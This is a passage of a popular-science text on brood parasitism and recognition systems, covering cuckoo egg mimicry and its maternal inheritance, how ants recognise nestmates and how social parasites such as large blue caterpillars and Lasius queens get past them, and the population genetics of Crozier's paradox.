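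Strictness also harms the drongos a little. In six of the 114 experiments, they removed one of their own eggs, and in four of those six they left the foreign egg in the nest.

### What a mother cuckoo passes on

A cuckoo lineage's ability to keep matching its hosts' eggs as they evolve depends on how daughters inherit the appearance of their eggs. If the relevant genes came from both parents, a female whose mother specialised in one host might inherit unsuitable genes from a father raised by a different host, and lay eggs that match neither host's. In 1933, the geneticist Reginald Punnett proposed that the genes for egg appearance are on the W sex chromosome. Female birds have one Z and one W, while males have two Zs, so daughters inherit their W only from their mother. A daughter would then lay her mother's type of egg whoever her father was.

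Spottiswoode, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic architecture facilitates then constrains adaptation in a host–parasite coevolutionary arms race*, tested this in cuckoo finches. They traced the female lines using mitochondrial DNA, which birds also inherit from their mothers. Finches that mimicked different host species always belonged to different female lines, and the deepest split between lines was about 2.3 million years old. Two lines parasitise prinias; one lays blue or white eggs and the other lays red or white eggs.

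The DNA that finches inherit from both parents showed no such division by host among 38 unrelated birds, so males and females raised by different hosts evidently interbreed. Mothers almost certainly pass on egg appearance through the W chromosome, because the few mitochondrial genes have other functions.

This inheritance keeps a line's mimicry intact, but two lines cannot combine their improvements. Most chromosomes come in pairs that exchange segments when an animal produces eggs or sperm, which creates new combinations of genes. The W chromosome has no matching partner and passes to daughters almost unchanged. If the blue line acquired a useful mutation, the red line could benefit only if it acquired a similar one.

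Olive-green eggs appear to be hard for cuckoo finches to match, because the shell needs both blue and red pigment and the two belong to separate cuckoo finch lines. Prinias' egg colours bear no relation to their female lines, which suggests that they inherit colour from both parents and so can mix the pigments. Punnett produced olive-green eggs by crossing chickens from blue-egg and red-egg breeds. The share of olive-green eggs among prinias has recently risen at the study site, and no cuckoo finch there is known to lay them.

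Spottiswoode and colleagues have not identified the pigment genes, so the constraint remains only a likely explanation. It might also help explain why cuckoo finch eggs have simpler patterns than prinia eggs. Alternatively, the finches may have started evolving patterned eggs later, since their closest relatives lay plain white eggs.

In common cuckoos, the evidence first came from blue eggs. *Ancient origin and maternal inheritance of blue cuckoo eggs* (2016) reported that females that lay blue eggs belong to a female line about 2.6 million years old but are otherwise genetically similar to other common cuckoos. *Genomic architecture of egg mimicry and its consequences for speciation* (Merondun, Fossøy and colleagues, 2025) extended the search to many egg types, using about 300 genomes from common cuckoos and 50 from their eastern relative, the oriental cuckoo.

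According to the Max Planck Institute for Biological Intelligence's *Cuckoos* (2025), common cuckoos inherit the background colour of their eggs almost entirely through the female line, but the pattern depends more on genes from both parents. The oriental cuckoos studied all laid eggs with a whitish-green background that differed only in pattern, and the researchers found no inheritance through the female line in these birds. Punnett's hypothesis therefore explains background colour better than it explains markings.

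When genes come from both parents, recombination can produce new egg patterns, but there is again a risk that the father will contribute genes for the wrong pattern. That risk would be smaller in regions where most cuckoos use similar hosts. *How common cuckoos adapt to multiple hosts* (2025) describes a geographic mosaic in which population structure and both kinds of inheritance contribute to the variety of eggs.

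The 2025 study also found that a gene possibly involved in egg colour had moved to the W from one of the chromosomes that both parents pass on. The W can therefore occasionally gain a gene, even though recombination cannot bring new material to most of it.

### Why hosts accept the chick

A reed warbler that notices a slightly wrong speckle on an egg will often still feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size. *Nestling discrimination without recognition* (Grim, Kleven and Mikulica, 2003) calls this contrast one of the great evolutionary puzzles. In 1993, Arnon Lotem proposed that the contrast arises from how hosts learn what their offspring look like.

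If hosts learn their template from their first brood, a first-time breeder with a cuckoo egg in her nest sees it alongside her own eggs and learns to accept both types. She will be vulnerable to similar cuckoo eggs later, but she will not reject her own. A newly hatched cuckoo chick, however, throws out the host's eggs and chicks, so a first-time breeder sees only the cuckoo. If she learned that chick as her template, she would reject her own chicks in every later brood.

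Suppose, for illustration, that cuckoos parasitise one brood in five, a brood is worth 10 to its parents, and deserting a cuckoo chick is worth 3 because it saves time and effort for another attempt. Of 100 pairs that learn from their first brood, 80 learn to recognise their own chicks and 20 learn to recognise the cuckoo chick as their own. In the next season, cuckoos parasitise 16 of the 80 pairs that learned correctly, and each of these gains 3 by deserting, for a total gain of 48. Of the 20 pairs that learned the cuckoo, 16 have chicks of their own and desert them. Even if each of these pairs also saves effort worth 3, it loses 7, for a total loss of 112, which is more than twice the gain.

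Changing the number of cuckoos would not change this conclusion, because the two groups of 16 would shrink or grow together. Learning to recognise chicks would benefit hosts only if deserting a cuckoo chick recovered more than half the value of a brood. By the time a pair could desert the chick, it has already destroyed their current brood. Learning to recognise eggs is much safer, since a pair that removes a cuckoo egg saves most of the brood, and a pair that learned from a clutch containing both its own eggs and a cuckoo's does no worse than if it had learned nothing.

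If hosts learn what their own eggs look like, inexperienced birds should be easier to fool. Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi (1992), in *Rejection of cuckoo eggs in relation to host age*, studied great reed warblers in Japan and found that younger breeders accepted cuckoo eggs more readily than older ones. They argued that a population in which some hosts accept and others reject may have reached a stable balance, whereas biologists had commonly assumed that such hosts were still evolving toward rejecting every cuckoo egg.

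Lotem's argument applies only to hosts that learn from the chicks in the nest, and hosts can reject cuckoo chicks in other ways. Grim and colleagues found that reed warblers deserted about 15% of cuckoo chicks and argued that the warblers could do this without recognising the chicks. Parents might, for instance, stop feeding a nest once it has needed care for longer than their own young would. This rule doesn't require them to learn what a chick looks like, so a cuckoo in the first brood could not disrupt it.

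The superb fairy-wren's password may avoid the problem in a different way. If a mother judges chicks against her own call, she cannot learn the wrong standard from a cuckoo.

Several hosts of bronze-cuckoos do reject cuckoo chicks. *Coevolution with hosts underpins speciation* (2024) reports that this rejection has favoured cuckoo chicks that look like the host's young, and that bronze-cuckoos using different hosts have diverged genetically even where they live in the same area. Male and female chicks both need to pass as the host's young, so a gene that only daughters inherit would not protect sons from rejection. A female bronze-cuckoo that mates with a male from another host may therefore produce chicks that match neither host's young. Common cuckoos mimic the host's eggs, which only females lay, so they can interbreed more freely, and they have remained a single species.

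## Nestmate recognition and its parasites

A cuckoo chick has to fool two parents, but an insect that settles in an ants' nest has to get past hundreds or thousands of workers, any of which may inspect and attack it. Many insects still manage it, and some live on the colony's food for a year or more. Social parasites, which are species that live off the labour of another species' colony, use several tricks, each exploiting a different step in how ants recognise nestmates.

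### The odour on an ant's body

An ant inspects another by running her antennae over its body to detect the waxy hydrocarbons that also serve as a marker in honeybees. These compounds hardly evaporate, so she has to touch the other ant or come very close. She then compares the blend with her template, as a guard bee does.

Hydrocarbons are chains of carbon atoms with hydrogen attached. *Neural Mechanisms and Information Processing in Recognition Systems* points out that selection for waterproofing alone should produce straight chains of more than 25 carbon atoms. Most insects, and ants in particular, instead carry complicated mixtures that include branched chains and chains with double bonds.

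Branching greatly increases the number of possible compounds. There is only one straight chain of 27 carbon atoms, but attaching one small branch (a methyl group) along it gives 13 different compounds, and attaching two at different points gives 156. According to *Cuticular Lipids as a Cross-Talk among Ants, Plants and Butterflies*, chains with two branches are specific to a species and sometimes to a colony, and several researchers consider them important for recognition. Straight chains are probably less useful because they differ only in length and occur everywhere.

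Colonies of the same species usually have the same compounds in different proportions, and these differences can be enough to tell close neighbours apart. *Genomic Architecture of Nestmate Recognition Cues in the Desert Ant* cites earlier tests on an Israeli beach in which workers distinguished nestmates from ants whose nest was 100 metres away.

### One odour per ant or one per colony

Workers in a colony differ genetically, so their bodies make somewhat different hydrocarbons. Crozier and Dix (1979), in *Analysis of two genetic models for the innate components of colony odor in social Hymenoptera*, proposed two ways these workers might still recognise one another.

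In the Individualistic model, each ant keeps the odour her own genes produce. Two ants tolerate each other only if they share at least one allele (version of the gene) at every gene that affects odour. In the Gestalt model, ants pass odour compounds to one another, which gives the colony a common odour, and two colonies merge only if they contain the same genetic mix of workers.

Crozier and Dix analysed colonies founded by one queen that had mated once. A male ant has only one copy of each gene, so all his daughters inherit the same alleles from him. In the Individualistic model, nestmates therefore always tolerate each other, but they also tolerate many strangers. If a single gene with ten equally common alleles affects odour, two unrelated workers share an allele 34% of the time. Reducing this figure to about 1% would take four such genes, or one gene with about 400 alleles.

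In the Gestalt model, the same single gene would work well if ants noticed every difference between blends. The colony's blend depends on three alleles, two from the queen and one from her mate, and two unrelated colonies have the same mix of workers only about 0.2% of the time. Crozier and Dix therefore considered a single odour gene possible in the Gestalt model but improbable in the Individualistic one. They thought the Gestalt model fitted most species better, although some evidence suggested that certain primitive ants might follow the Individualistic model.

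Later work supports the idea that ants share their odour. They spread hydrocarbons by grooming one another and by feeding one another mouth to mouth. In *Wax On, Wax Off*, Bos, Grinsted and Holman (2011) used chemical analysis and behavioural tests on the ant *Camponotus aethiops* to show that hydrocarbons also pass between ants through the nest soil, and that this affects recognition.

In *Formica exsecta*, the compounds that signal nest membership are abundant on adult workers and on cocoons, but *The Scent of Ant Brood* reports that the developing ants inside the cocoons have only minimal quantities. This suggests that young ants acquire the colony's shared odour early in adult life.

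Which model holds matters a great deal for parasites, because an outsider may be able to acquire an ant's odour by touching her, but not her alleles.

### Added and missing compounds

In *Ants recognize foes and not friends*, Guerrieri, Nehring and colleagues (2009) tested whether a missing compound counts against a stranger as much as an extra one, as it would if ants simply measured how far an odour was from their template. They fed synthetic hydrocarbons to some workers of the carpenter ant *Camponotus herculeanus* to change their body odour, then observed how other workers reacted.

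Carpenter ant workers attacked ants that carried an additional hydrocarbon but were not aggressive towards ants that were missing a hydrocarbon. The researchers tested straight, one-branched and two-branched chains, and only the two-branched compound had an effect. They concluded that the ants recognise strangers by odours that are new to the colony, rather than recognising nestmates.

Suppose a colony's odour consists of compounds A, B and C. On this view, workers would attack an ant that carried A, B, C and D but accept one that carried only A and B. Neighbouring colonies have the same compounds in different proportions. Because proportions add up to 100%, a neighbour with less of one compound has more of another, and workers can detect it if they treat an excess as they treat a new compound, which this experiment did not test. They would be much worse at detecting an insect that carried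 hardly any hydrocarbons.

### How ants learn and update the template

A colony's odour changes over time, so its workers have to keep updating their templates. Biologists disagree about where in the nervous system an ant stores her template. It might be a memory in the brain, formed by associating odours with experiences such as grooming or being attacked. Alternatively, her antennae and the first stage of odour processing might stop responding to odours that are constantly present, so that she notices only new ones. The second explanation fits Guerrieri and colleagues' result well, because she would not notice a missing compound.

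In *Exposure to non-nestmate odors changes the odorant receptor profile*, Bey, Alex and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in the odorant receptors in the antennae of a leaf-cutting ant, *Acromyrmex echinatior*. For three days they exposed each of 42 groups of eight to ten ants, taken from seven colonies, to hydrocarbons from another colony of the same species, hydrocarbons from a related species, or the solvent alone. On the fourth day they measured how long ants held their jaws open in threat when they met the foreign odour.

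Ants exposed only to solvent threatened the odour of the other species for a median of 0.5 seconds, and a quarter of them for 2.8 seconds or more. At least three-quarters of the ants that had lived with the odour did not threaten it. The results for odours of the same species were less clear, because the effect depended on which colony the ants came from.

The researchers then measured the activity of odour-receptor genes in the antennae of ants from two colonies. Of 435 receptor genes, 52 differed in activity between the colonies when the ants had been exposed only to solvent. After both colonies had lived with the same foreign odour, only six or seven genes differed, depending on whether the odour came from the same species or the other one. We would expect this convergence if ants adjust their receptors to the odours around them.

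Each of these comparisons used only nine or ten ants, and in one of the two colonies no single receptor gene changed clearly. Bey and colleagues measured gene activity rather than the number of working receptors, and they did not test whether the changes in the antennae caused the drop in aggression. The behavioural result is more secure because it agrees with earlier studies of several other social insects. It also matters more for parasites, because it means that workers can get used to the odour of another species in three days.

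### No single template to copy

Esponda and Gordon (2015), in *Distributed nestmate recognition in ants*, argue that a colony has no single template. In their model, each ant draws her own boundary between acceptable and unacceptable odours, based on the ants she has met. She recognises only some strangers, but her nestmates recognise others. If each ant independently has a chance *p* of recognising a particular stranger, the chance that at least one of *n* ants does so is

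1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 0.1, ten ants would catch 65% of strangers and thirty ants would catch 96%.

The model explains a puzzling result from experiments by Roulston and others, in which one ant met one ant, one met 25, or five met five. The last two arrangements both allow 25 pairings, but fights were more common with five on each side. Esponda and Gordon assume that a fight requires recognition on both sides. If *p* is 0.3, the model gives fights in 9% of one-against-one tests, 30% of one-against-25 tests and 69% of five-against-five tests. The second figure is lower than the third because a single ant that doesn't recognise one member of the other colony won't recognise the other 24 either. The observed frequencies followed this order in all but two pairs of colonies.

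A second test is less convincing. In a study by Van Wilgenburg and others, 52% of first encounters between strangers were aggressive, and 78% of ants responded to a second ant from the same foreign colony as they had to the first. If each ant had a 52% chance of aggression in every encounter, only 50% would have responded the same way twice. However, ants were just as consistent when the second stranger came from a different colony than the first. This consistency would also occur if some ants were more aggressive than others, whatever the odour. Esponda and Gordon reply that the colonies' odours may have grown more alike in the laboratory.

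If Esponda and Gordon are right, matching the colony's average odour may not be enough for a parasite. Even if each worker had only a 0.5% chance of objecting to it, at least one of a thousand workers would almost certainly object. *Testing learning as alternative to the blank slate hypothesis* notes that honeybees discriminate against strangers inside the hive as well as at the entrance, and that most workers can presumably recognise strangers, although few serve as guards.

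### Ways into the nest

One way for a parasite to enter an ant nest is to make the host's hydrocarbons, as the caterpillars of some butterflies do before they ever meet an ant. *Host specificity pattern and chemical deception in a social parasite of ants* compares compounds washed from the caterpillars' surface with the odours of the local ants. The caterpillars were collected within six hours of leaving their food plant, to make sure that they had not yet met ants. The worker's antennae and template work properly when she checks such a caterpillar, but the odour she detects is false.

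An outsider can instead take the odour from the ants themselves. The queen of the Japanese ant *Polyrhachis lamellidens* takes over colonies of a carpenter ant. *Initial parasitic behaviour of the temporary social parasitic ant Polyrhachis lamellidens* describes how she first finds host workers, climbs onto them and rubs their entire bodies, which biologists regard as preparation for entering the nest. Acquired odour is also a false marker, but unlike a parasite that makes its own, one that acquires it needs no genes for producing the host's compounds and picks up the odour of the particular colony it is about to enter.

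Some intruders avoid attack by carrying almost no odour, because workers recognise strangers by their unfamiliar compounds. In *Various Chemical Strategies to Deceive Ants in Three Arhopala Species*, Inui, Shimizu-kaya and colleagues (2015) studied three related butterflies whose caterpillars eat plants that ants defend. The caterpillars of one species matched the ants' hydrocarbons well. The ants attended these caterpillars, and even dummies coated with their surface chemicals, so the odour alone was enough to attract attention. The caterpillars of a second species had no hydrocarbons, and the ants did not attack them either. Ants may find it hard to evolve a defence against such intruders if their own young also carry little odour, because workers that attacked anything without the colony's odour might kill their own sisters.

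The third butterfly species had hydrocarbons that did not match the ants', but its caterpillars also survived, so matching odour is evidently not the only way to be tolerated.

Some parasites instead change the template that workers compare odours with. When the paper wasp *Polistes nimphus* takes over a nest of *P. dominulus*, she covers the original queen's marks with her own hydrocarbons. *Changes in the Hydrocarbon Proportions of Colony Odor and Their Consequences* reports that workers that later emerged in these nests learned the usurper's odour from the nest and tolerated her, while workers from undisturbed nests attacked usurpers. The usurper's odour is genuine, but workers in the usurped nests compare it with the wrong template. These workers also accepted *P. nimphus* strangers from elsewhere.

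An outsider may also prevent workers from acting on what they detect. Two Asian ants, *Camponotus rufifemur* and *Crematogaster modiglianii*, share nests. According to *Crematoenones*, the *Camponotus* workers did not distinguish dead *Crematogaster* workers of their partner colony from those of other colonies, but they did distinguish extracts of the ants' surface compounds, especially the hydrocarbons. They could therefore detect the difference, but something seems to have kept them from responding to it on whole ants. The study identifies a class of surface compounds, the crematoenones, that act as an appeasement signal. These ants are partners rather than host and parasite, but a parasite could use the same method.

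### Large blue butterflies

Large blue butterflies (*Maculinea*, also called *Phengaris*) have some of the best-studied disguises. A female lays her eggs on a particular plant. Each caterpillar feeds inside the flowers for two or three weeks, then drops to the ground and waits for a foraging *Myrmica* ant to carry it to the nest. *The Microbiome of the Maculinea-Myrmica Host-Parasite Interaction* reports that the caterpillar then spends 11 months in the nest, or 23 if it develops slowly. The caterpillars of some species eat the ants' young. Those of the Alcon blue and *Maculinea rebeli* imitate ant larvae, and workers feed them directly while the colony's own larvae may starve.

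*A mosaic of chemical coevolution in a large blue butterfly* (Nash, Als and colleagues, 2008) compared the surface chemistry of Alcon blue caterpillars with that of two of their host ants, *Myrmica rubra* and *M. ruginodis*. Caterpillars that matched the ants more closely exploited their colonies more easily.

The two hosts differed in how their odours varied from place to place. Populations of *M. rubra* were genetically distinct, and their pattern of odours suggested an ongoing arms race with the butterfly. *M. ruginodis* had no such genetic divisions. Its queens disperse widely and, according to National Geographic's *Evolutionary arms race turns ants into babysitters for Alcon blue butterflies*, often mate with males from distant populations that never meet the butterfly.

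Such mating can stop a population from adapting. Suppose a new allele changes a colony's odour enough to protect it, and protected colonies leave 10% more descendants. While the allele is rare, if 2% of the genes in each generation come from places without the butterfly, where the allele is absent, it becomes about 8% more common per generation (1.1 × 0.98 = 1.08). If 20% come from such places, it becomes 12% less common per generation (1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88) and disappears.

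Nash thinks the butterfly relies on *M. ruginodis* as a reserve host when the local *M. rubra* has become too hard to fool. He also found at least one place where *M. rubra* had a very different odour but no Alcon blues lived nearby, and he thinks this population won its arms race with the butterfly. He may be right, but the odour might also differ for some unrelated reason. Evidence that Alcon blues once lived there would help decide between the two explanations.

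Ants learn their colony's odour, so if a mutation changes the odour of an *M. rubra* colony, the workers' templates can change with it, and the new odour need not cause confusion inside the nest. This gives *M. rubra* an advantage over the coral snake, whose predators would not avoid it if its rings turned green.

The caterpillar's disguise changes after it enters the nest. *Mimetic host shifts in an endangered social parasite of ants* describes an experiment in which *M. rebeli* caterpillars lived with ants for six weeks and were then isolated for five days. During isolation, odour acquired from the ants fades and the hungry caterpillars release their own secretions, so the researchers could distinguish what a caterpillar makes from what it picks up.

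Once a caterpillar is inside a nest, its first disguise seems to matter less. Alcon blue caterpillars can survive for several weeks after a different species of ant takes over their nest. *Host Ant Change of a Socially Parasitic Butterfly (Phengaris alcon)* found that far fewer caterpillars died after such a change than usually die when their first host adopts them. This may be because caterpillars that have lived with ants are better at acquiring a new odour, but they are also larger and older, and the weakest have already died.

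### Imitating a queen's sounds

Odour gets a caterpillar accepted, but acceptance does not explain why workers neglect their own larvae to feed it. Sound may be part of the explanation. Ants make faint noises that work only over short distances. According to *Variation in Butterfly Larval Acoustics*, ants use them when recruiting foragers, mating, threatening, raising the alarm and interacting between castes (queens and workers).

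In 2009, Francesca Barbero and colleagues reported that *Myrmica schencki* queens make different sounds from workers, and that caterpillars and pupae of the butterfly *M. rebeli* make sounds like the queens'. When the researchers played recordings to workers, the queens' sounds drew more attention and protection than the workers' sounds did, and the sounds of the caterpillars and pupae had similar effects. The caterpillar's odour leads workers to accept it as a member of the colony, and its sounds seem to give it high status there.

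The recordings came without any odour, so the experiment shows that the sounds alone affect workers, but not how much they add when a caterpillar already has the right odour and begs like an ant larva.

Workers presumably have little reason to doubt a queen's sound, because normally only queens make it and anything inside the nest has already passed the odour test. A parasite that passes that test can therefore benefit from imitating the sound, which the colony has no separate way to check.

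### Queens that make workers kill their mother

In some ant species, a newly mated queen founds her colony by taking over another species' nest. She has to get rid of the resident queen, and the host workers then raise the invader's young until the workers die out. Biologists knew that some invading queens kill the resident themselves, as *Lasius reginae* does by throttling her, but for most such species nobody knew how the resident dies.

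The first detailed account of a different method came from hobbyists in Japan. About 20 years ago, Taku Shimada, who keeps ants and blogs about them, saw host workers kill their own queen after a *Lasius umbratus* queen entered the colony. According to *Ant keepers contribute to the science of colony foundation by parasitic Lasius* (Myrmecological News Blog, 2026), his observations and another ant keeper's became a scientific paper only after Keizo Takasuka, a Kyushu University biologist who studies parasitic wasps, found them online. Shimada, Yuji Tanaka and Takasuka published the paper in 2025.

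The takeover has two stages. In the first, the invader acquires the host's odour. The researchers housed each parasitic queen with a few host workers and cocoons, and Kyushu University's *Parasitic matricide, ants chemically compel host workers to kill their own queen* (2025) reports that one night was enough for her to pick up the odour. When the researchers let her into the colony, the workers mostly ignored her. Some fed her mouth to mouth, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *These Parasitic Ant Queens Found a Sneaky Way to Stage a Coup*. Takasuka says that without that night, workers would have attacked her immediately.

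In the second stage, she approaches the resident queen and sprays her with abdominal fluid. Science News' *This parasitic ant tricks workers into committing matricide* details one takeover by each species.

| Invading queen | Host species | Sprays | Death of the host queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lasius orientalis* | *L. flavus* | 16 in 20 hours | After four days |
| *Lasius umbratus* | *L. japonicus* | 2 | Within half a day |

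In both cases the workers attacked their mother until she died, then accepted the invader, who soon began to lay eggs.

The researchers think the fluid is formic acid, which many ants spray at enemies and which can also warn nestmates of danger. Invaders and hosts belong to the same genus, so the hosts would recognise it. But nobody had tested synthetic formic acid on a queen, and Takasuka acknowledges that another chemical may be involved.

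The spray may spoil the queen's marker by making her smell like a stranger to the workers, much as an added hydrocarbon did with the carpenter ants. Or the workers may still recognise her but attack because an alarm chemical in the spray provokes them to attack whatever carries it. Takasuka's description, in which the workers perceive their mother as a threat to the colony, fits both explanations. An experimenter could distinguish between them by treating some queens with formic acid and others with a harmless, unfamiliar hydrocarbon. If the workers attacked only the queens treated with formic acid, alarm would be the better explanation.

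Either way, the invader exploits both of the errors a receiver can make. Like most parasites, it depends on workers accepting an outsider, but it also causes them to reject their own queen, who carries the colony's true marker.

The evidence comes from very few takeovers, in captive colonies kept in small containers. It does not show how often invasions succeed in the wild, where a queen must find and subdue host workers without help. Christine Johnson, a behavioural ecologist at the American Museum of Natural History, told Science News that a colony that accepts a new queen will not necessarily adopt her young. But two species used the same method although social parasitism evolved separately in their lineages, so the method is unlikely to be peculiar to one captive queen. Letting the workers do the killing may also be safer for an invader than fighting.

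Workers sometimes kill a queen for their own benefit. Giehr and Heinze (2021) report in *Queen execution in a monogynous ant* that workers of a *Temnothorax* species drove out or killed their colony's only queen soon after hibernation. The colonies lost workers and brood, but the surviving workers produced sons from unfertilised eggs for several years. In the *Lasius* takeovers, the benefit appears to go to the invader. The *Temnothorax* colonies show that workers without a queen can still produce sons, a chance they could lose by serving an impostor. If *Lasius* workers can lay eggs too, selection might favour those that reject the invader even after their mother's death.

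### Why contact is enough

An outsider can easily acquire a colony's shared odour without knowing the blend or being able to make it. Colony members keep their odour uniform by constantly exchanging compounds, regardless of who takes part. Grooming, feeding and contact with the nest therefore bring an outsider's odour into line with the colony's, just as they do for a young worker. The workers' templates also shift towards any odour they live with, so the templates and the outsider's odour converge.

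An outsider must survive long enough to take on the colony's odour. Suppose that each contact with a worker replaces a twentieth of the outsider's remaining odour, and that the first contact has a 10% chance of being fatal, with the risk falling in proportion to the odour that remains. An outsider that walks straight into the nest has about a 15% chance of surviving 50 contacts, after which 8% of its own odour is left. If it could reach that stage safely elsewhere, it would have an 87% chance of surviving its next 50 contacts inside the nest. That is why a *Lasius* queen gains so much from a night with a few workers, and why it makes sense for a *Polyrhachis* queen to rub herself on workers before she enters the nest.

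Colonies cannot easily close this route. If workers stopped exchanging compounds, they would lose their common odour and have to tolerate a wide range of individual ones. If they learned the template once and never changed it, parasites could not gradually teach them a new odour, but the workers would attack their own nestmates as the colony's odour changed. A fixed template also fails if the parasite gets in before the workers learn it, as the usurping wasps do.

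The evidence that hosts succeed is clearer for the first encounter. Workers attack an unprepared *Lasius* queen at once, and many large blue caterpillars die when ants first adopt them. Where *M. rubra* has evolved an unusual odour, caterpillars that make the old one should also fail at this point, before they have had time to acquire the colony's odour. But a new odour gives no protection against a parasite that copies the odour of whichever colony it touches. The hosts' best chance against such a parasite is to keep it away from every worker, including those foraging outside the nest.

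## Crozier's paradox

A guard ant can pick out strangers only if colonies smell different, and those differences come partly from genes. The biologist Ross Crozier modelled the genetics of colony odour in 1979. In *Genetic clonal recognition abilities in marine invertebrates must be maintained by selection for something else* (1986), he argued that animals that recognise one another by inherited markers tend to destroy the variety of markers that recognition needs. Biologists call this Crozier's paradox. A species would face it even without parasites or impostors.

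### Why common markers spread

Suppose every animal in a population inherits a blue or an orange marker and helps any partner whose marker matches its own. With probability *r*, the partner is a relative that inherited the same marker from the same ancestor. Otherwise the partner is a random member of the population, who has the same marker with probability *x*, the marker's frequency. The chance of a match is therefore

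*r* + (1 − *r*)*x*.

If *r* is 0.25 and 80% of the animals are blue, a blue animal finds a match with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85, and an orange animal with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.40. Suppose a helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 3. Both carry the same marker, so each match brings that marker's bearers a net gain of 2. Blue animals then gain 1.70 on average and orange animals 0.80.

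If an animal's fitness would be 10 without any help, blue animals have 11.7 and orange ones 10.8, and the blue share rises from 80% to 81.25% in one generation. The gap widens as blue becomes more common, and after about thirty generations fewer than 1% of the animals are orange. An even split would be an unstable equilibrium, because any excess of either colour would grow. Meeting relatives more often slows this process but doesn't stop it. With *r* at 0.75, the initial gains would be 1.90 for blue animals and 1.60 for orange ones.

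Rousset and Roze (2007), in *Constraints on the Origin and Maintenance of Genetic Kin Recognition*, reached the same result for a population that lives in small groups with some movement between them. When selection is weak, with any number of markers, helping preserves marker diversity only if it lowers the helper's fitness more than it raises the recipient's, and under that condition helping would not evolve.

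The argument holds whenever a match leaves the two animals better off in total than a mismatch does, even if neither helps the other. Females of one digger wasp species replace eggs in each other's nests, and the hosts sometimes reject the foreign egg. Field, Accleton and Foster (2018), in *Crozier's Effect and the Acceptance of Intraspecific Brood Parasites*, found that rejection wastes more parental investment than acceptance. Since the same females act as both hosts and parasites, a female with a rare marker would be involved in more rejections, whether as host or parasite. If an acceptance wasted 1 unit of the pair's investment and a rejection wasted 3, every match would save 2 units, and blue would increase relative to orange as before.

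When researchers exchanged wasp offspring between nests, they found no sign that females responded to genetic differences. We would expect this if selection had removed the markers, though the wasps may never have had any.

### How this differs from mimicry

Unlike mimics, the blue animals in the example carry their own marker and help whenever they find a match. But as blue spreads, a match becomes weaker evidence of kinship. The animals already read each other's markers perfectly, so sharper senses would not solve the problem.

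A blue animal also does better as blue spreads, because more of the population will help it, whereas a mimic does best while it is rare. Mimicry therefore tends to limit itself, but the loss of marker diversity speeds up until only one marker is left. An unusual marker helped territory owners, but it does not help these animals, because they compare others with themselves.

### Why helping stops paying

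By Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads if the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the cost to the helper. Relatedness here means how much more likely the recipient is than a random animal to carry the same gene. Some matched partners are relatives and the rest match by chance. If helpers are equally common among bearers of every marker, the relatedness of matched partners is the proportion of matches that come from shared ancestry, or

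*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)*x*).

With *r* at 0.25 and a benefit of 3, this gives the following results.

| Frequency of the marker | Chance of a match | Relatedness of matched partners | Benefit × relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 0.63 | 1.88 |
| 50% | 63% | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 80% | 85% | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Helping reduces the helper's fitness by 1, so it is advantageous only while the marker's frequency is below two-thirds. Once every animal is blue, helpers help everybody, and the average partner is not related closely enough for helping to be advantageous. An animal that carries the marker but never helps receives as much help as the others without losing fitness by helping. Such cheats multiply, and helping declines. Cheats therefore spread only after honest helpers have eliminated the variety of markers.

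Helping could survive without recognition if *r* were above one-third, because selection would then favour helping everybody. In Rousset and Roze's population, selection does not favour helping everybody even then, because relatives that stay near one another also compete for the same places, and this competition cancels the benefit of helping them.

### Could cheats save the rare markers?

According to Rousset and Roze, Alan Grafen argued in 1990 that Crozier reached his conclusion only because he left out cheats. In the table, cheats would spread among animals with an 80% marker but not among those with a 20% marker. An orange animal would still find fewer matches, but each match would be more likely to help. If every orange animal helped, orange would start to gain on blue once fewer than about 47% of blue animals helped.

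Sex keeps mixing the genes for marker and helping, so when an orange helper mates with a blue cheat, some of their offspring are orange cheats. Rousset and Roze found that the association between rare markers and helping is usually too weak to outweigh the advantage of common markers. In one set of calculations, with six adults in each group and one in ten arriving from elsewhere, two markers could persist only if the genes for marker and helping were close together on a chromosome. If a quarter of the adults came from elsewhere, no stable mixture of markers existed in groups of more than two adults.

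In earlier simulations by Robert Axelrod, Ross Hammond and Grafen, selective helpers stayed common. Rousset and Roze attribute this partly to a high mutation rate, which kept replacing lost markers. In their own example, the population stayed at a steady mixture when the mutation rate was one in 1,000, but helping and marker variety rose and collapsed in large cycles when it was one in 100,000.

Opinion at the time favoured Crozier. *Social evolution* (2007), a commentary on the decline of genetic kin recognition, argued that such recognition is rare because it is inherently unstable. Many biologists concluded that animals have to rely on other evidence of kinship, such as growing up in the same nest or learning a song from relatives.

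### Searching for a match

In those models, a meeting between animals with different markers was a wasted opportunity to help. Scott, Grafen and West (2022), in *Multiple social encounters can eliminate Crozier’s paradox and stabilise genetic kin recognition*, let an animal look for another partner instead. After each mismatch, it moves on to a new partner with probability *α* and otherwise gives up. If the chance of a match in one meeting is *M*, the chance of eventually finding one is

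*M* / (1 − *α*(1 − *M*)).

The next table applies this to the population that is 80% blue, assuming that searching is free and everybody helps.

| *α* | Blue animals that find a match | Orange animals that find a match | Blue gain | Orange gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 40% | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 98% | 87% | 1.97 | 1.74 |
| 0.99 | 99.8% | 98.5% | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

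With unlimited searching, the advantage of the common marker disappears. That alone would only make the colours equal, and chance could still eliminate one. But Grafen's effect remains, because a matched orange partner is still more likely to be a relative than a matched blue one. The University of Oxford's *Solving ‘Crozier’s paradox’ shows genetic kin recognition can evolve easily* compares this to surnames, since two people called Smith are probably unrelated, but two called Fernsby may well be family.

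Cheats therefore spread among the blue animals, while orange animals keep helping each other and orange becomes more common. As it does, orange becomes a less reliable sign of kinship, so its advantage fades before it can take over. In the model, unlimited searching without penalty preserved the variety of markers wherever it was worthwhile to help relatives selectively.

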